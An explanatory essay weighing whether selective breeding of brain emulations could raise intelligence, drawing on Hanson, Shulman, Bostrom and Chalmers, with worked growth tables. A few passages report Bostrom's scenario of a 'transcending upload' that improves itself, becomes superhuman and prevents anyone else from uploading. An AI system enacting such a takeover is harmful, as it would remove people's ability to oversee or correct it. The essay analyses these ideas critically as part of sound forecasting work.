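# Selective breeding of brain emulations: how far copying and choosing the ablest could raise intelligence

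## What brain emulations are and how selection among copies would work

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. It is also called an "upload" or an "em". No human emulation exists. If one did, the people running it could copy it like any other program, alter some of the copies, test them all, keep the ablest and repeat the process with those, roughly as a breeder keeps the best animals of each generation. How far this would raise intelligence is disputed.

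### Copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the basic plan as scanning one brain in detail and building from the scan a model so faithful that it behaves essentially as the original did. They call a model an emulation if it reproduces the brain's internal chain of causes, and a simulation if it matches only the outward results. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the language model will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

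Realistic behaviour is weak evidence that an emulation copies a brain accurately. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a map of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The simulated fly walked in a highly realistic way, even though the combination makes no biological sense. Anyone hoping to improve a brain by altering a model of it needs the model to match the brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Otherwise, they will learn nothing about the brain from the alterations.

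Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for three decades that someone could build a brain emulation without knowing how thought arises. He compares it to running an old program on a new computer. You can watch what the program does, guess how it works and write a new version. Or you can write an emulator, which makes the new computer act like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. The emulator's author has to understand the old machine but, as Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, need not understand the old software. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) calls doing this with a brain "porting" it. The engineer needs a good enough model of how each part of the brain, whether a synapse, a cell or a small cluster of cells, changes when signals reach it.

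Emulating a brain requires a scan, a model of each cell and synapse, and enough computing power to run all the models together at a useful speed. Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces the cells and their connections, and the modeller has to work out from the images how each cell and synapse behaves.

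Brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that there is a level of detail, well above single atoms, below which finer processes don't matter to what the brain does as a whole. If no such level exists, they say, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most of the experts put the level somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside cells, though a few wanted more detail. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that emulation requires some understanding of brain function, if only to know which data to collect and whether the result is working.

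Today's work falls far short of emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses at about one cubic millimetre, and Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that nobody has uploaded even a fly. If emulation succeeds, a laboratory could own a working copy of a brilliant mathematician's brain and have no idea what makes it brilliant. The laboratory could not design a better one, but it could still experiment, and experiments in software would be much cheaper than any on living people.

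### What being software permits

An emulation's state is data, so one computer can copy it to another. The two minds are identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differ. The copy starts with every skill the original had. By contrast, Sotala (2012) notes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a human child usually needs two or three decades before it can do productive work.

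The same data can also be stored as a saved state, a record of an emulation at one moment from which its keepers can start any number of identical copies. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that emulations could afford to save one at least every five minutes of their own experience.

Saved states matter most for experiments. An experimenter could give one copy a geometry lesson, then return to the saved state and give another copy a different lesson, and neither would remember the other's. Kaufman (2013), in *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, points out that this allows randomised trials in which the experimental group and the control group are the same person. Ordinary research on teaching has to average over pupils who differ in many ways, and using copies would remove most of that noise, but not all of it. Sandberg and Bostrom expect copies to diverge through random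 noise or chaotic dynamics even under identical treatment, so a careful experimenter would run each lesson many times before trusting the result.

Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, over a range from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would complete a year of study in less than nine hours.

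Deleting a copy frees the computer for the next one. Hanson thinks that erasing a copy only hours old would usually count as "a rather small loss". *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, responded, "Really?" Large-scale selection depends on whether Hanson is right, because nearly every copy would be surplus by the end of the day.

### One round, from start to finish

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) sketches a procedure that combines these abilities, using thousands or millions of copies at a time. Each cycle, or round, begins when the experimenters choose a template, the emulation from which all that round's copies come. They start many copies from a single saved state of the template. They change the brain model or training of some copies, called variants, and leave others unchanged for comparison. Every copy takes the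 same tests. The experimenters use the best copy as the template for the next round and delete or store the others.

Suppose a laboratory has scanned the brain of a number theorist who is good at seeing early which approaches will fail. The laboratory runs the emulation for a few weeks and saves its state on a morning when the emulation is rested and thinking at its sharpest. It then starts several hundred copies from that state, each with the same memories and the same half-finished proof in mind.

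The laboratory leaves one group of copies unchanged. In a second group it makes the synapses of one brain region strengthen slightly faster during learning, and in a third it imitates a low dose of a stimulant. All three take the same month-long course in a branch of geometry that the mathematician never studied. A fourth group, also unchanged, spends the month on a different course in the same subject, built around worked examples. At the end, all the copies attempt the same unfamiliar problems.

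Most copies with an altered brain do worse than the untouched ones. Some lose track of long arguments, and a few become agitated, so the laboratory stops those early. A handful do better, but with several hundred copies, the top scorer may just have been lucky. The laboratory therefore returns to the saved state, makes the promising changes again in fresh copies and tests them on new problems. Suppose one change, faster learning in a single brain region, still helps. The staff also check for harm that geometry problems would not reveal, such as bad sleep or a loss of interest in old friends.

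For the next template, they can keep the winning copy, with its month of geometry. Or they can make the winning change in the original saved state, which loses the geometry but gives them a mind no older than the one they started with. A project that means to run for many rounds would probably want the second option at least some of the time. Hanson argues that minds grow inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, and that after a few centuries of experience an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones. A lineage, meaning all the copies and variants descended from one scanned person, would eventually reach that point if every template inherited all its predecessors' experience.

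### Three sources of difference

The laboratory in this story changed the emulations' brains and lessons, and it could also have scanned a different person. These are three separate sources of improvement, and a forecast that treats them as one will be wrong, because two of them eventually stop producing gains.

Choosing whom to scan may bring the largest single gain. Hanson told Horgan that most emulations would descend from the few hundred humans who turn out most productive in that world. This makes sense, since a laboratory that can copy anyone has little reason to copy the second best. But the gain comes only once, because after the laboratory has scanned the ablest willing person, a wider search can find only somebody slightly better, and people more talented than that have to be born and grow up first.

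Emulation could make teaching more effective than it is now. By restarting an emulation from the same saved state, a laboratory could compare more teaching methods in a week than a school system tries in a generation, then train one copy well and duplicate it. But the brain being taught limits how much it can learn. Hanson suggested in 1994 that an emulation might eventually reach the end of its capacity for new skills, as old software does. Each improvement in teaching leaves less to gain from the next, because it brings the brain closer to the best it can do.

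Changing the brain model is the only one of the three sources that experimenters can in principle repeat without limit, and the hope of going far beyond the ablest human rests on it. They could imitate a drug, an operation or a genetic variant, and could also try alterations that no living tissue would tolerate. The changed model then becomes the template for further changes. But being able to make a hundredth change is no evidence that it would help, and Sotala, who takes the procedure seriously, expects emulations to be harder to modify than AI systems designed to be easy to understand.

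### More copies, faster copies and better minds

An owner of emulations might also spend money on more copies or faster ones instead of a better mind. With the same processing power, the laboratory could run a thousand copies of its mathematician at human speed or one copy at a thousand times that speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that running an emulation faster takes more computation but about the same memory, so the single fast copy would need less memory than the thousand slower ones.

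Running more copies helps when the work can be divided. A thousand copies could try a thousand approaches to one conjecture, although they would share the same habits and blind spots, which Hanson thought might handicap them in creative jobs. If each step depends on the one before, it helps to run a copy faster. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster gains more than an extra month of thinking in a year. Kaufman doubted that speed of thought is the main limit on good ideas.

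Selection among emulations is meant to produce better minds, which get more out of the same hour of thought and may solve problems that the original would never have solved in any number of hours. Copying supplies the variants to test, and running them faster shortens the wait for results, but both are valuable even without selection. Most of Hanson's picture of an economy transformed by emulations requires only fast-running copies of very able people. One can accept that whole picture and still doubt that repeated selection would produce anyone much cleverer than the people first scanned.

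### Where opinions divide

One view, which builds on Shulman's procedure, is that each round of selection would add to the last and intelligence would rise quickly. Hanson thinks brains are too complex and too poorly understood for more than "a limited set of tweaks" to help. A third view is that selection might work, but other routes to greater intelligence, above all AI designed without copying a brain, would overtake it.

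The first two views differ on how often a small change to a working brain improves it, how much each round of selection gains for the resources it uses, and whether the gains continue after many rounds. The third also considers timing, since even steady gains lose their importance if something else reaches the same level of intelligence sooner. All three also depend on what else changes in a mind when it is selected for ability, and on who would consent to the process or could stop it.

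## The case that selection would raise intelligence quickly

The case for fast gains developed over about two decades, beginning with work by Hanson, who doubts the conclusion. In 1994 he asked how quickly the values of emulations would change once people could copy them. He expected ordinary competition to favour emulations willing to work for low wages. He wrote that values might change even faster if someone combined crude ways of altering a mind, such as the equivalent of a psychoactive drug "or even torture", with the ability to rerun an experiment from an identical starting point. He did not advocate such experiments, and he suspected that nobody would need them because human values are already varied and flexible. But he thought that if they worked, somebody would probably use them.

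Hanson's remark was about what emulations would want, not how clever they could become, but the same method works for any trait. An experimenter who can make a crude change, look at the result and go back to the start only has to recognise the trait, whether it is patience with long hours or a gift for algebra, and does not need to know how a brain produces it.

### A mind that improves itself

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, added the idea of a runaway process. The paper lists a "take-over by a transcending upload" among the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Bostrom thought that uploading a mind would make it much easier to enhance. Its owners could run it faster, give it more computing resources or streamline its architecture. Past a certain point, the enhanced upload might work out how to make itself smarter, and the smarter version would be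 better at designing the next improvement. If this happened suddenly, one upload could become superhuman while everybody else stayed at roughly the same level, and it could prevent anyone else from uploading.

In this scenario, a single mind redesigns itself, without copying or selection. Bostrom does not explain how it would become able to do that. An emulated neuroscientist would wake up knowing no more about how its brain works than the neuroscientist did on the day of the scan. Running it faster would give it more time to study the problem, but somebody would have to know which parts of its architecture it could do without before streamlining it. Selection could produce a mind able to redesign itself, because selection requires much less understanding of the brain.

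### Gains that add up

Shulman published a procedure for doing this eight years later. He contrasted it with a simpler way to get more work out of an emulation, which is to find the saved state in which it works best, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. This might increase output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour, but the owner gets the increase only once. He thought repeated rounds of selection could matter more, because each would start with the improvements of the last.

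Shulman concedes that most changes to the brain model would probably leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill. Only in some cases might they make it more productive. Failure is the normal result, then, and the procedure copes with it by making failure cheap. No surgeon could try an operation that harms 999 patients in every thousand. An experimenter with saved states could, provided that the tests pick out the thousandth patient. (Whether the other 999 would agree to it is a separate matter.)

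Some of the discoveries would depend on quirks of the emulation the experimenters studied, while others would work on unrelated emulations too. Gains could come faster from changes that help almost any brain, because laboratories working on different people could pool their results. If a change helps only one mathematician, experimenters would have to find every later improvement within that mathematician's lineage.

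Throughout this part of his paper, Shulman writes about productivity, which includes more than intelligence. A copy might get more done because it tires less easily, or because it has stopped caring about anything except work. He does not estimate the size of the gains. The runaway process appears later in the paper, where he cites Bostrom's scenario as one of the dangers of emulations.

### Why copying alone would not be enough

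In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) examined the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent systems make still more intelligent ones and each step speeds the next. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual tasks could design machines more capable than itself.

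Chalmers thinks a lot depends on how people produce the first machine of human-level intelligence. He calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds, but it is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same problem. Past a certain point, a more accurate emulation is only a closer match to the person who was scanned. Chalmers at first says only that emulation is "not obviously extendible", but a few lines later he says that emulation on its own will not produce anything more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and that some other method has to supplement it.

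He suggests that emulation could still help if emulated researchers worked on the problem at high speed or in large groups, if scientists used emulations to learn how brains think, or if somebody modified an emulation to make it more intelligent. Separately, he discusses artificial evolution, in which programmers vary a population of AI programs and keep the best. He thinks this method can probably be extended, because anyone who had evolved a program to human level could expect to go further by improving the evolutionary algorithm or running it for longer.

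Selective breeding of emulations joins two methods that Chalmers keeps apart. Scanning a brain produces a human-level mind, and selection offers a way to improve it. Chalmers's reason for thinking that artificial evolution is extendible does not carry over very well to this combination. A process that had evolved a human-level mind from nothing would have a long record of successful steps, so it would be reasonable to expect another. A laboratory that scans a brain reaches human level before its selection process has improved anything. Natural selection has such a record, but it worked on genes, which shape a brain while it grows. Adjusting the synapses of a finished adult brain is a different operation and might have a very different success rate. Chalmers's argument therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that emulation needs something like selection than to the claim that selection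 would work.

### Emulations that breed themselves

By 2016 some proponents had combined these ideas in a proposal to run an evolutionary algorithm on emulations. Such an algorithm changes many candidates, scores the results, and makes the next set from the best. The emulations could run it on themselves and select for something like general intelligence, and the proponents thought this would probably be enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

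They agree with Shulman that the average change would do harm, and they expect the process to create many psychologically broken copies. They answer the worry that brains are too fragile for the process to work at all by claiming that brains are surprisingly resilient. Many people function well with damaged or malformed brains, including some who have had a whole hemisphere surgically removed. They add that electrical stimulation already improves performance on some narrow tasks.

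Resilience helps the search, because if every alteration wrecked the brain, the experimenters would have nothing to compare. But a person who manages well with half a brain is evidence that large changes can be survivable, which is far from evidence that they can be improvements. The claim about electrical stimulation is more relevant because it concerns brains that got better at something, but it covers only narrow tasks, and the proponents want general intelligence.

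Proponents' best argument is that selection might not have to go very far. It could stop at Bostrom's "certain point", where understanding replaces trial and error. By then it would have produced emulations somewhat more intelligent than any human, who would work out how to improve themselves deliberately or would design an AI from scratch.

This makes the case much easier to believe, though nobody has said where that point lies. Selection matters to this plan only if the point lies within a fairly narrow range. A laboratory that can emulate one outstanding neuroscientist can run thousands of fast copies without breeding anything. If those copies could work out how to redesign a brain, the laboratory would not need selection, and if the problem were far beyond them, a slightly better neuroscientist might not solve it either.

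### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case has four premises:

1. Useful variation exists. Some changes to a working emulation's brain or training make it abler.
2. Experimenters can detect it. Their tests separate real improvements from lucky scores and hidden damage.
3. Improvements accumulate. A change that helped in one round still helps after later changes, and later rounds keep finding new ones.
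4. Smarter variants improve the process. They choose better changes to try, write better tests, or come to understand the brain well enough to redesign it.

If emulations vary in ability, the ablest can be identified, and gains accumulate, ability would rise with each round. If smarter variants also improved the process, ability would rise faster.

The literature gives reasons to hope that some alterations to emulations would raise intelligence, but it doesn't estimate how many would. Shulman says only that some might help. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), discussing Hanson's *The Age of Em*, suggests that altering emulations could achieve more than giving people drugs, because an emulation has no body to suffer side effects and the experimenter can apply a simulated drug to one small region of the brain. The review compares such tinkering to changing the background colour of a web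 page without knowing the language it is written in. Most people could manage that by trial and error, but the background colour is about the easiest thing on the page to change, and improving the whole site the same way would take far more luck. Useful alterations would exist whether one in a hundred worked or one in ten million, but finding them at the lower rate would take far more trials.

Detection has the firmest support. Slate Star Codex points out that brain scientists today struggle to open up a living brain without killing its owner, and that governments would object if they tried. Emulation might remove both obstacles. Researchers could run Kaufman's trials on copies of one person and reload any copy that died. But everyone assumes that the experimenters have a good test. This is plausible for the emulated mathematician, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding one,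 so examiners can recognise a correct proof that they could never have written. Nobody explains what the equivalent would be for general intelligence, especially once the variants are cleverer than the people who set the test. Proponents of evolutionary algorithms also admit that the only way to judge a brain may be to let it spend a long time on hard problems. Each round of selection would then take a long time as the emulations experience it, even if fast hardware made it quick for everyone else.

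Shulman's description of generations of templates assumes that gains would accumulate, and Chalmers gives an argument that they would. The usual worry is that improvement by small steps will stop at a design that no small change can improve, even if a much better one exists nearby. Chalmers thinks this is less likely to happen to intelligence, because minds can vary in so many ways that some small change will probably still help. He adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought humans close to the highest intelligence possible. Designers can also skip the small steps by identifying a promising kind of mind that differs substantially from existing ones and building it directly.

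Making a large change in one step requires a designer who can predict the result, and the attraction of selection is that it works without that foresight. The number of possible paths makes a permanent dead end less likely, but it does not help a laboratory find the right path. Even if every human brain had a path to higher intelligence, finding it could take a million years of trial and error.

The remaining premise is that smarter variants improve the process. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine this. Chalmers calls the assumption behind it the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he says that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing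 of importance. The comparison is a good reason to think that small differences in ability can have large effects. It does not show that each further improvement to a mind would be as easy to find as the last, and Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

Improvement by selection leaves a further gap. Chalmers notes that only some abilities are self-amplifying, meaning that having more of the ability makes one better at creating systems that have more of it. Skill at geometry probably isn't one of them. A laboratory could breed better and better geometers without any of them knowing how to improve an emulation. For each generation to help improve the next, the laboratory would have to select for the skills its own staff use, perhaps by starting with a neuroscientist, or rely on general intelligence carrying over from one field to another.

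### How quick "quickly" could be

In Chalmers's illustration, the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Comparing this pattern with two others shows how much the outcome depends on accumulation and feedback. In each case below, the template's ability starts at 1 and rises by 10% in the first round.

| Size of each round's gain | Ability after 10 rounds | Ability after 50 rounds | Rounds needed for a hundredfold increase |
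|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on) | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never gets there |
| Stays at a tenth of the original's ability | 2.0 | 6.0 | 990 |
| Stays at a tenth of the current template's ability | 2.6 | 117 | 49 |

If a template's skill at finding improvements rises in proportion to its ability, the gains follow the bottom row. If the laboratory keeps finding improvements at the same rate, without help from its variants, the gains follow the middle row.

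If each round is a month-long course and every copy runs at a thousand times human speed, a round takes about 43 minutes. The hundredfold increase then takes a day and a half with feedback and about a month without it, which most people would still call quick. This ignores testing time and assumes that the laboratory has enough computers to run all its copies that fast.

The figures also depend on a scale on which "a hundred times as intelligent" is meaningful. Chalmers points out that the same series of minds can look explosive on one scale and unimpressive on another, such as a logarithmic one, so a forecast has to use a scale that fits ordinary judgements of intelligence. But changing the scale would not help a lineage whose gains halve each time, which would level off at 21% above the person first scanned. Faster computers would only get it to that level sooner.

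## The case that only a limited set of changes would help

Hanson's forecast of a world full of emulations depends on their staying recognisably human. If laboratories could keep breeding better minds, economics and psychology based on people would soon be a poor guide to how those minds would behave. In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), Hanson assumes that people can copy emulations and run them at many speeds, but cannot usefully reorganise them "beyond a limited set of tweaks". He picks some assumptions because they seem most likely and others because they keep the scenario simple enough to analyse, so this assumption alone is weak evidence that selection would fail.

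The argument goes back to *If Uploads Come First*. The scientists in Hanson's scenario understand only the brain's small units. That is enough to copy a brain but not to rearrange it, because they do not know what the larger parts are or what depends on them. Hanson wrote that people would keep much the same motives and mental abilities inside, whatever they added on the outside.

Hanson also said that researchers might learn enough about the brain's high-level organisation to change it substantially, perhaps by merging two copies into one mind, which would end the era of uploads. His claim therefore covers a limited period. In the book's *Introduction*, he guesses that the early era of emulations might last only a year or two, though it would feel like several millennia to a typical fast emulation. He told Horgan that he did not know what would come next. If selection achieved little for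 two years and then produced rapid gains, most people would still say that intelligence had risen quickly.

### How much selection Hanson expects

Hanson expects very strong selection among the people scanned, with most wages going to the thousand most productive lineages, which he calls clans. A thousand people out of eight billion is one in eight million, and he compares the winners to Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state. But he still expects almost all emulations to have psychological features near the range of human variation.

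Selection would continue after the scan. According to Hanson, emulations would want workers whose productivity varies little, but trainees whose productivity varies a lot. An employer could give many copies of one young emulation different early experiences, see which turned out best and copy that one for the job. This is much of Shulman's procedure. But these copies would differ only in their training, and the gains from that eventually run out.

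Hanson also allows for changes to the brain model. He expects that by the time a thousand people have been scanned and a thousand useful tweaks are available, almost all wages will have fallen to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation. These numbers of people and tweaks are estimates of how much variety a labour market needs before competition drives wages down, not of how much intelligence would rise. A tweak can be useful without affecting intelligence. Hanson suggests, for example, that emulations might suppress their sex drive, which could leave them more time for work.

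In the book's chapter *Variations*, he comes closest to estimating the gain. He expects that after an initial burst of exploration, the range of feasible tweaks will grow slowly and "perhaps" not add much value. He doesn't quantify either the burst or the slow growth. He does think new tweaks would be worth something, since he expects them to help the top few lineages slowly increase their share of the economy.

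If a thousand tweaks each raised ability by 0.5% and one mind could use them all, its ability would rise nearly 150-fold. If only twenty suited any particular mind, and each added 1%, the total gain would be 22%. Hanson's forecast fits the second case much better than the first. To defend it, he needs to explain why most tweaks would be small, suit only some people or jobs, or interfere with one another.

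### Why an evolved brain would be hard to redesign

In 1994 Hanson wrote that evolution had built the brain largely by leaving old, complex systems alone and wrapping new modules around them. This is more relevant to selective breeding than most arguments from complexity, because evolution, like selective breeding, works without understanding the brain. If evolution mostly added to old systems instead of reworking them, a laboratory that selects blindly might also be limited mostly to additions. But the laboratory could still add new modules, and evolution got from an ape's brain to a human one under the same restriction.

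Hanson (2016) gave a second reason in a mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*. His critic thought engineers could extract a generic human mind from a collection of emulations, keep the important personal memories and clear out the accumulated clutter. Hanson asked him to imagine dozens of financial programs written decades ago, all doing similar jobs. The engineer has only their object code, the raw instructions the machine runs, and not the readable version the programmers wrote. Working out a general financial system from these would be very hard, and Hanson thought the brain was similar "spaghetti object code".

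The critic replied that brains are modular and organise themselves using a few principles. He pointed to devices that read signals from a few hundred electrodes in the brain and move a limb, bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord. He argued that the brain must divide into usable parts if such crude equipment can replace whole stages of its processing. Hanson answered that this was one piece of evidence, and that nobody knew whether brains were more modular than ordinary software or whether their many parts were all "written" in the same language.

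That is a fair answer to someone who says that redesign would be easy. But if nobody knows how modular the brain is, Hanson doesn't know either. The two men were also arguing about whether engineers could take a mind apart and rebuild it, which is harder than what Shulman proposes, because a breeder of emulations never has to extract the general design. The comparison with object code counts against breeding only if random changes to a brain fail about as often as random changes to a compiled program, which usually do nothing or make it crash. Finding out how often small changes improve real brains would take experiments.

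In his 1994 case for emulation, Hanson argued that a workable model of the brain must exist partly because brain states are stable against small disturbances. A brain that can absorb small errors in the model can also survive a lot of experimenting, but it may cancel out small improvements too. He also warned that models that were not quite good enough would probably go mad or attempt suicide because they got important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. So some changes might have almost no effect and others might do severe damage, and the useful ones would have to lie in between.

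### Whether copying a brain requires understanding it

Critics have objected that Hanson assumes the people who emulate brains would know too little about how brains work. They argue that anyone who could build a perfect copy of a working car would surely know something about how cars work, so people able to emulate a brain should know enough to improve it.

Hanson told Horgan that explaining something "isn't all or nothing". Biologists only partly understand many organs, yet engineers have made working replacements for many of the body's systems. An emulation would be another such replacement, and knowing how each type of brain cell processes signals would be enough to build it.

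This answers the objection as the critics put it. A carmaker copies a car by making its parts to a design, but the builder of an emulation copies an arrangement that nobody designed. Still, knowing how the units work gives the builder some power over the whole. Someone who knows how a certain type of synapse strengthens can make every synapse of that type strengthen faster. Players of old video games have found cheats in a similar way, without understanding the program, by changing one number in the computer's memory after another until their character stopped losing lives. They couldn't expect to get a better-designed game that way, however long they kept at it. Hanson's tweaks are roughly like the cheats, while the gains that Shulman's supporters hope for are more like a better-designed game.

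Critics have also suggested that, instead of making random changes, engineers could copy the richer branching of nerve cells that goes with some gene variants linked to intelligence. In an emulation of an adult, this would be more complicated than changing a number, because genes affect how a brain grows, and new branches find their connections during that growth. An engineer adding branches to a finished brain would have to decide where each one should connect, which requires the larger-scale knowledge that Hanson thinks will be missing.

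It is harder to see why emulations would continue to lack a science of the brain. In Hanson's scenario, emulations of some of the ablest people who ever lived run at around a thousand times human speed, with access to exact records of every cell in their own brains. In two calendar years, they would have about two thousand years to study those records. Hanson expects innovation to matter less to their economy than to ours, because theirs would grow mainly by adding workers. That explains why their economy could do without a science of the brain, but not why two thousand years of work would fail to produce one. Hanson could reply that the brain is that hard to understand, but this is a much bolder claim than the claim that the first emulations will be poorly understood.

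### How ageing limits a lineage

Hanson claims that minds grow inflexible with experience, and this would apply to every template that keeps its memories. Most emulations would work near their peak age, which he puts between 50 years and a few centuries of experience. After that they would have to end or retire, usually to a much slower and cheaper speed.

How much this limits selection depends on how long each round takes. Suppose a lineage has 300 useful years and each round adds a tenth of the original's ability. With month-long rounds, it could complete 3,600 rounds, but it would need only 990, or less than 83 years, to become a hundred times as able as the original. If it took ten years to tell whether a variant was really more intelligent, the lineage would have time for only thirty rounds and would end up four times as able as the original.

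Going back to a young saved state for each template avoids this limit, but the result must then be retrained. At a thousand times human speed, ten years of retraining would take less than four days. Ageing would then make selection slower and more expensive, but would not prevent it.

Hanson's comparison with software points to a more serious problem. When he asked his critic whether old programs could be made young again, he was referring to software rot, in which a program becomes harder to change as changes accumulate. The usual remedy is refactoring, or reorganising a program's code without altering what it does, which he said was very hard and had only limited success. He wrote that in 2016, before AI tools made refactoring easier, but those tools usually work from readable source code, which nobody has for a brain. If altered brain models rot in the same way, going back to a young saved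 state would remove the old memories but not solve the problem, because the laboratory would put every earlier alteration back in and each new one would still have to work with all the rest.

### The trouble with one template for everything

Shulman suggested in a paper that a group of emulations could keep its members' aims the same by repeatedly replacing them with fresh copies of one saved state. In a 2011 blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objected that this could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them in different ways, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind.

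Suppose one copy of the number theorist from the earlier example spends a year on geometry and scores 130 on a geometry test but 90 on an algebra test. A second copy spends the year on algebra and gets the reverse scores. A third divides its time and scores 112 on both. A laboratory looking for a single template would choose the third because it has the best average, but that copy scores 18 points lower in each subject than the specialist.

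The laboratory could keep both specialists and breed from each. Hanson expects something similar, with all the workers in each range of jobs copied from one intensively trained emulation. But progress in the geometry line would then not improve the algebra line, and a project to raise general intelligence would become many separate projects to raise particular skills.

His objection is strongest for things that copies learn, because learning changes connections throughout a brain and nobody knows how to transfer those changes to another one. It is weaker for deliberate changes to the brain model. If faster learning in one region helps the geometer and a simulated stimulant helps the algebraist, the laboratory can make both changes in a fresh copy and test whether they interfere with each other.

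### How confident Hanson is, and what would count against him

According to a second-hand account, Hanson was not very confident that selection would fail, but expected it to have little effect on society even if it worked. That fits his picture of the economy, in which most growth comes from adding workers who are already as able at their jobs as Olympic champions are at their sports. Making those workers somewhat cleverer would then change less than one might think. His expectation of little effect would be much harder to believe if selection produced a mind that could redesign itself.

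Bostrom, who described a runaway upload in 2002, later considered a possibility closer to Hanson's view. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (included in the collection *brain emulation*), he writes that emulations might surpass humanity only in speed and numbers, without becoming better thinkers. He introduces the idea with "perhaps" and gives little argument for it.

Hanson expects an initial burst of useful tweaks, so a few impressive early results would not refute him, but a lineage that kept improving long afterwards would. If the five-hundredth change, made on top of the previous 499, raised ability as much as the fifth had, and did so on kinds of problem the laboratory had never used for selection, the set of useful changes would not be limited in any way that mattered. Researchers could look for this before anyone emulates a human, by selecting emulated mice for how quickly they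 learn unfamiliar tasks. Hanson also expects merging to become possible only after scientists understand the brain's larger organisation, so it would count against him if someone merged two separately trained copies into one mind that kept both sets of skills before then.

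## The case that other routes would overtake selection

Selection could work well and still matter little if something easier got the same results first. A laboratory might make all the progress it wanted with unmodified copies of very able people. Or engineers might build AI that outperforms every human before anyone emulates a human brain, which would leave little reason to breed emulations for intelligence.

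### Engineers who improve their own software

Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, imagines a project with a billion dollars and perhaps thousands of engineers. The project has just made running an emulation cheaper than hiring a skilled worker. From then on, its cheapest way to add an engineer is to copy one it has already scanned. A copy can study an unfamiliar subject at high speed, and the project can then duplicate the trained copy. The copies are no cleverer than the people first scanned, but they make the emulation software more efficient, so the same computers can run more copies, which improve the software further.

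Shulman was answering a blog post by Hanson, who expected the first emulations to be wasteful. Hanson thought engineers would try many shortcuts, checking that the emulation stayed sane, and would easily make emulations hundreds or thousands of times cheaper. He expected most of these savings to come from many small improvements, and thought further savings would soon become hard to find.

Critics of the post replied that anyone able to make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would also be able to upgrade it. If so, efficient copies and better minds would arrive together. Hanson answered that the savings would come from removing detail that the first emulation never needed. His argument is stronger, because an engineer removing useless detail only has to check that behaviour stays the same, while an upgrade requires finding something better.

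### What ten times the hardware would do

Shulman describes the loop with three quantities:

- *s* is the stock of knowledge, counted in researcher-years spent on improving emulation design.
- *h* is the amount of hardware the project has.
- *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

Multiplying *h* by *e* gives the project's hardware capacity, the number of emulations its computers could run at ordinary human speed. If they all do research, knowledge grows at that rate:

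*ds/dt = h · e(s)*

The efficiency *e* depends on *s*, because what the researchers learn lets the software run on less computing power. Shulman treats *h* as fixed in the short run. He argues that steady doubling requires "a very specific function" linking efficiency to knowledge, and a different one for each amount of hardware. With much less hardware, progress would become very slow, and with ten times as much, he expects an immediate explosion.

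One reader asked whether anybody could explain this using equations. A simple way to try, which is not Shulman's own, is to suppose that *e = c·s^k*, where *c* and *k* are constants. Each doubling of knowledge then multiplies efficiency by 2^*k*, and the growth equation becomes *ds/dt = h·c·s^k*. If *s₀* is the knowledge at the start, there are three cases:

- If *k* is below 1, *s = [s₀^(1−k) + (1−k)·h·c·t]^(1/(1−k))*. Knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
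- If *k* is exactly 1, *s = s₀·exp(h·c·t)*. Growth is exponential, with a doubling time of *ln 2/(h·c)*.
- If *k* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and *s* becomes infinite at time *1/[(k−1)·h·c·s₀^(k−1)]*. A real project would hit some physical limit before then.

Suppose 2,000 people have worked on the software for ten years, or 20,000 researcher-years, and the project can now run 2,000 emulated engineers. The table shows how long it would take to make the software ten times as efficient, and then ten times as efficient again.

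| Value of *k* | First tenfold gain | Second tenfold gain | First gain with ten times the hardware | Second gain with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 years | 1,800 years | 18 years | 180 years |
| 1 | 23 years | 23 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 6.8 years | 2.2 years | 8 months | 2.6 months |

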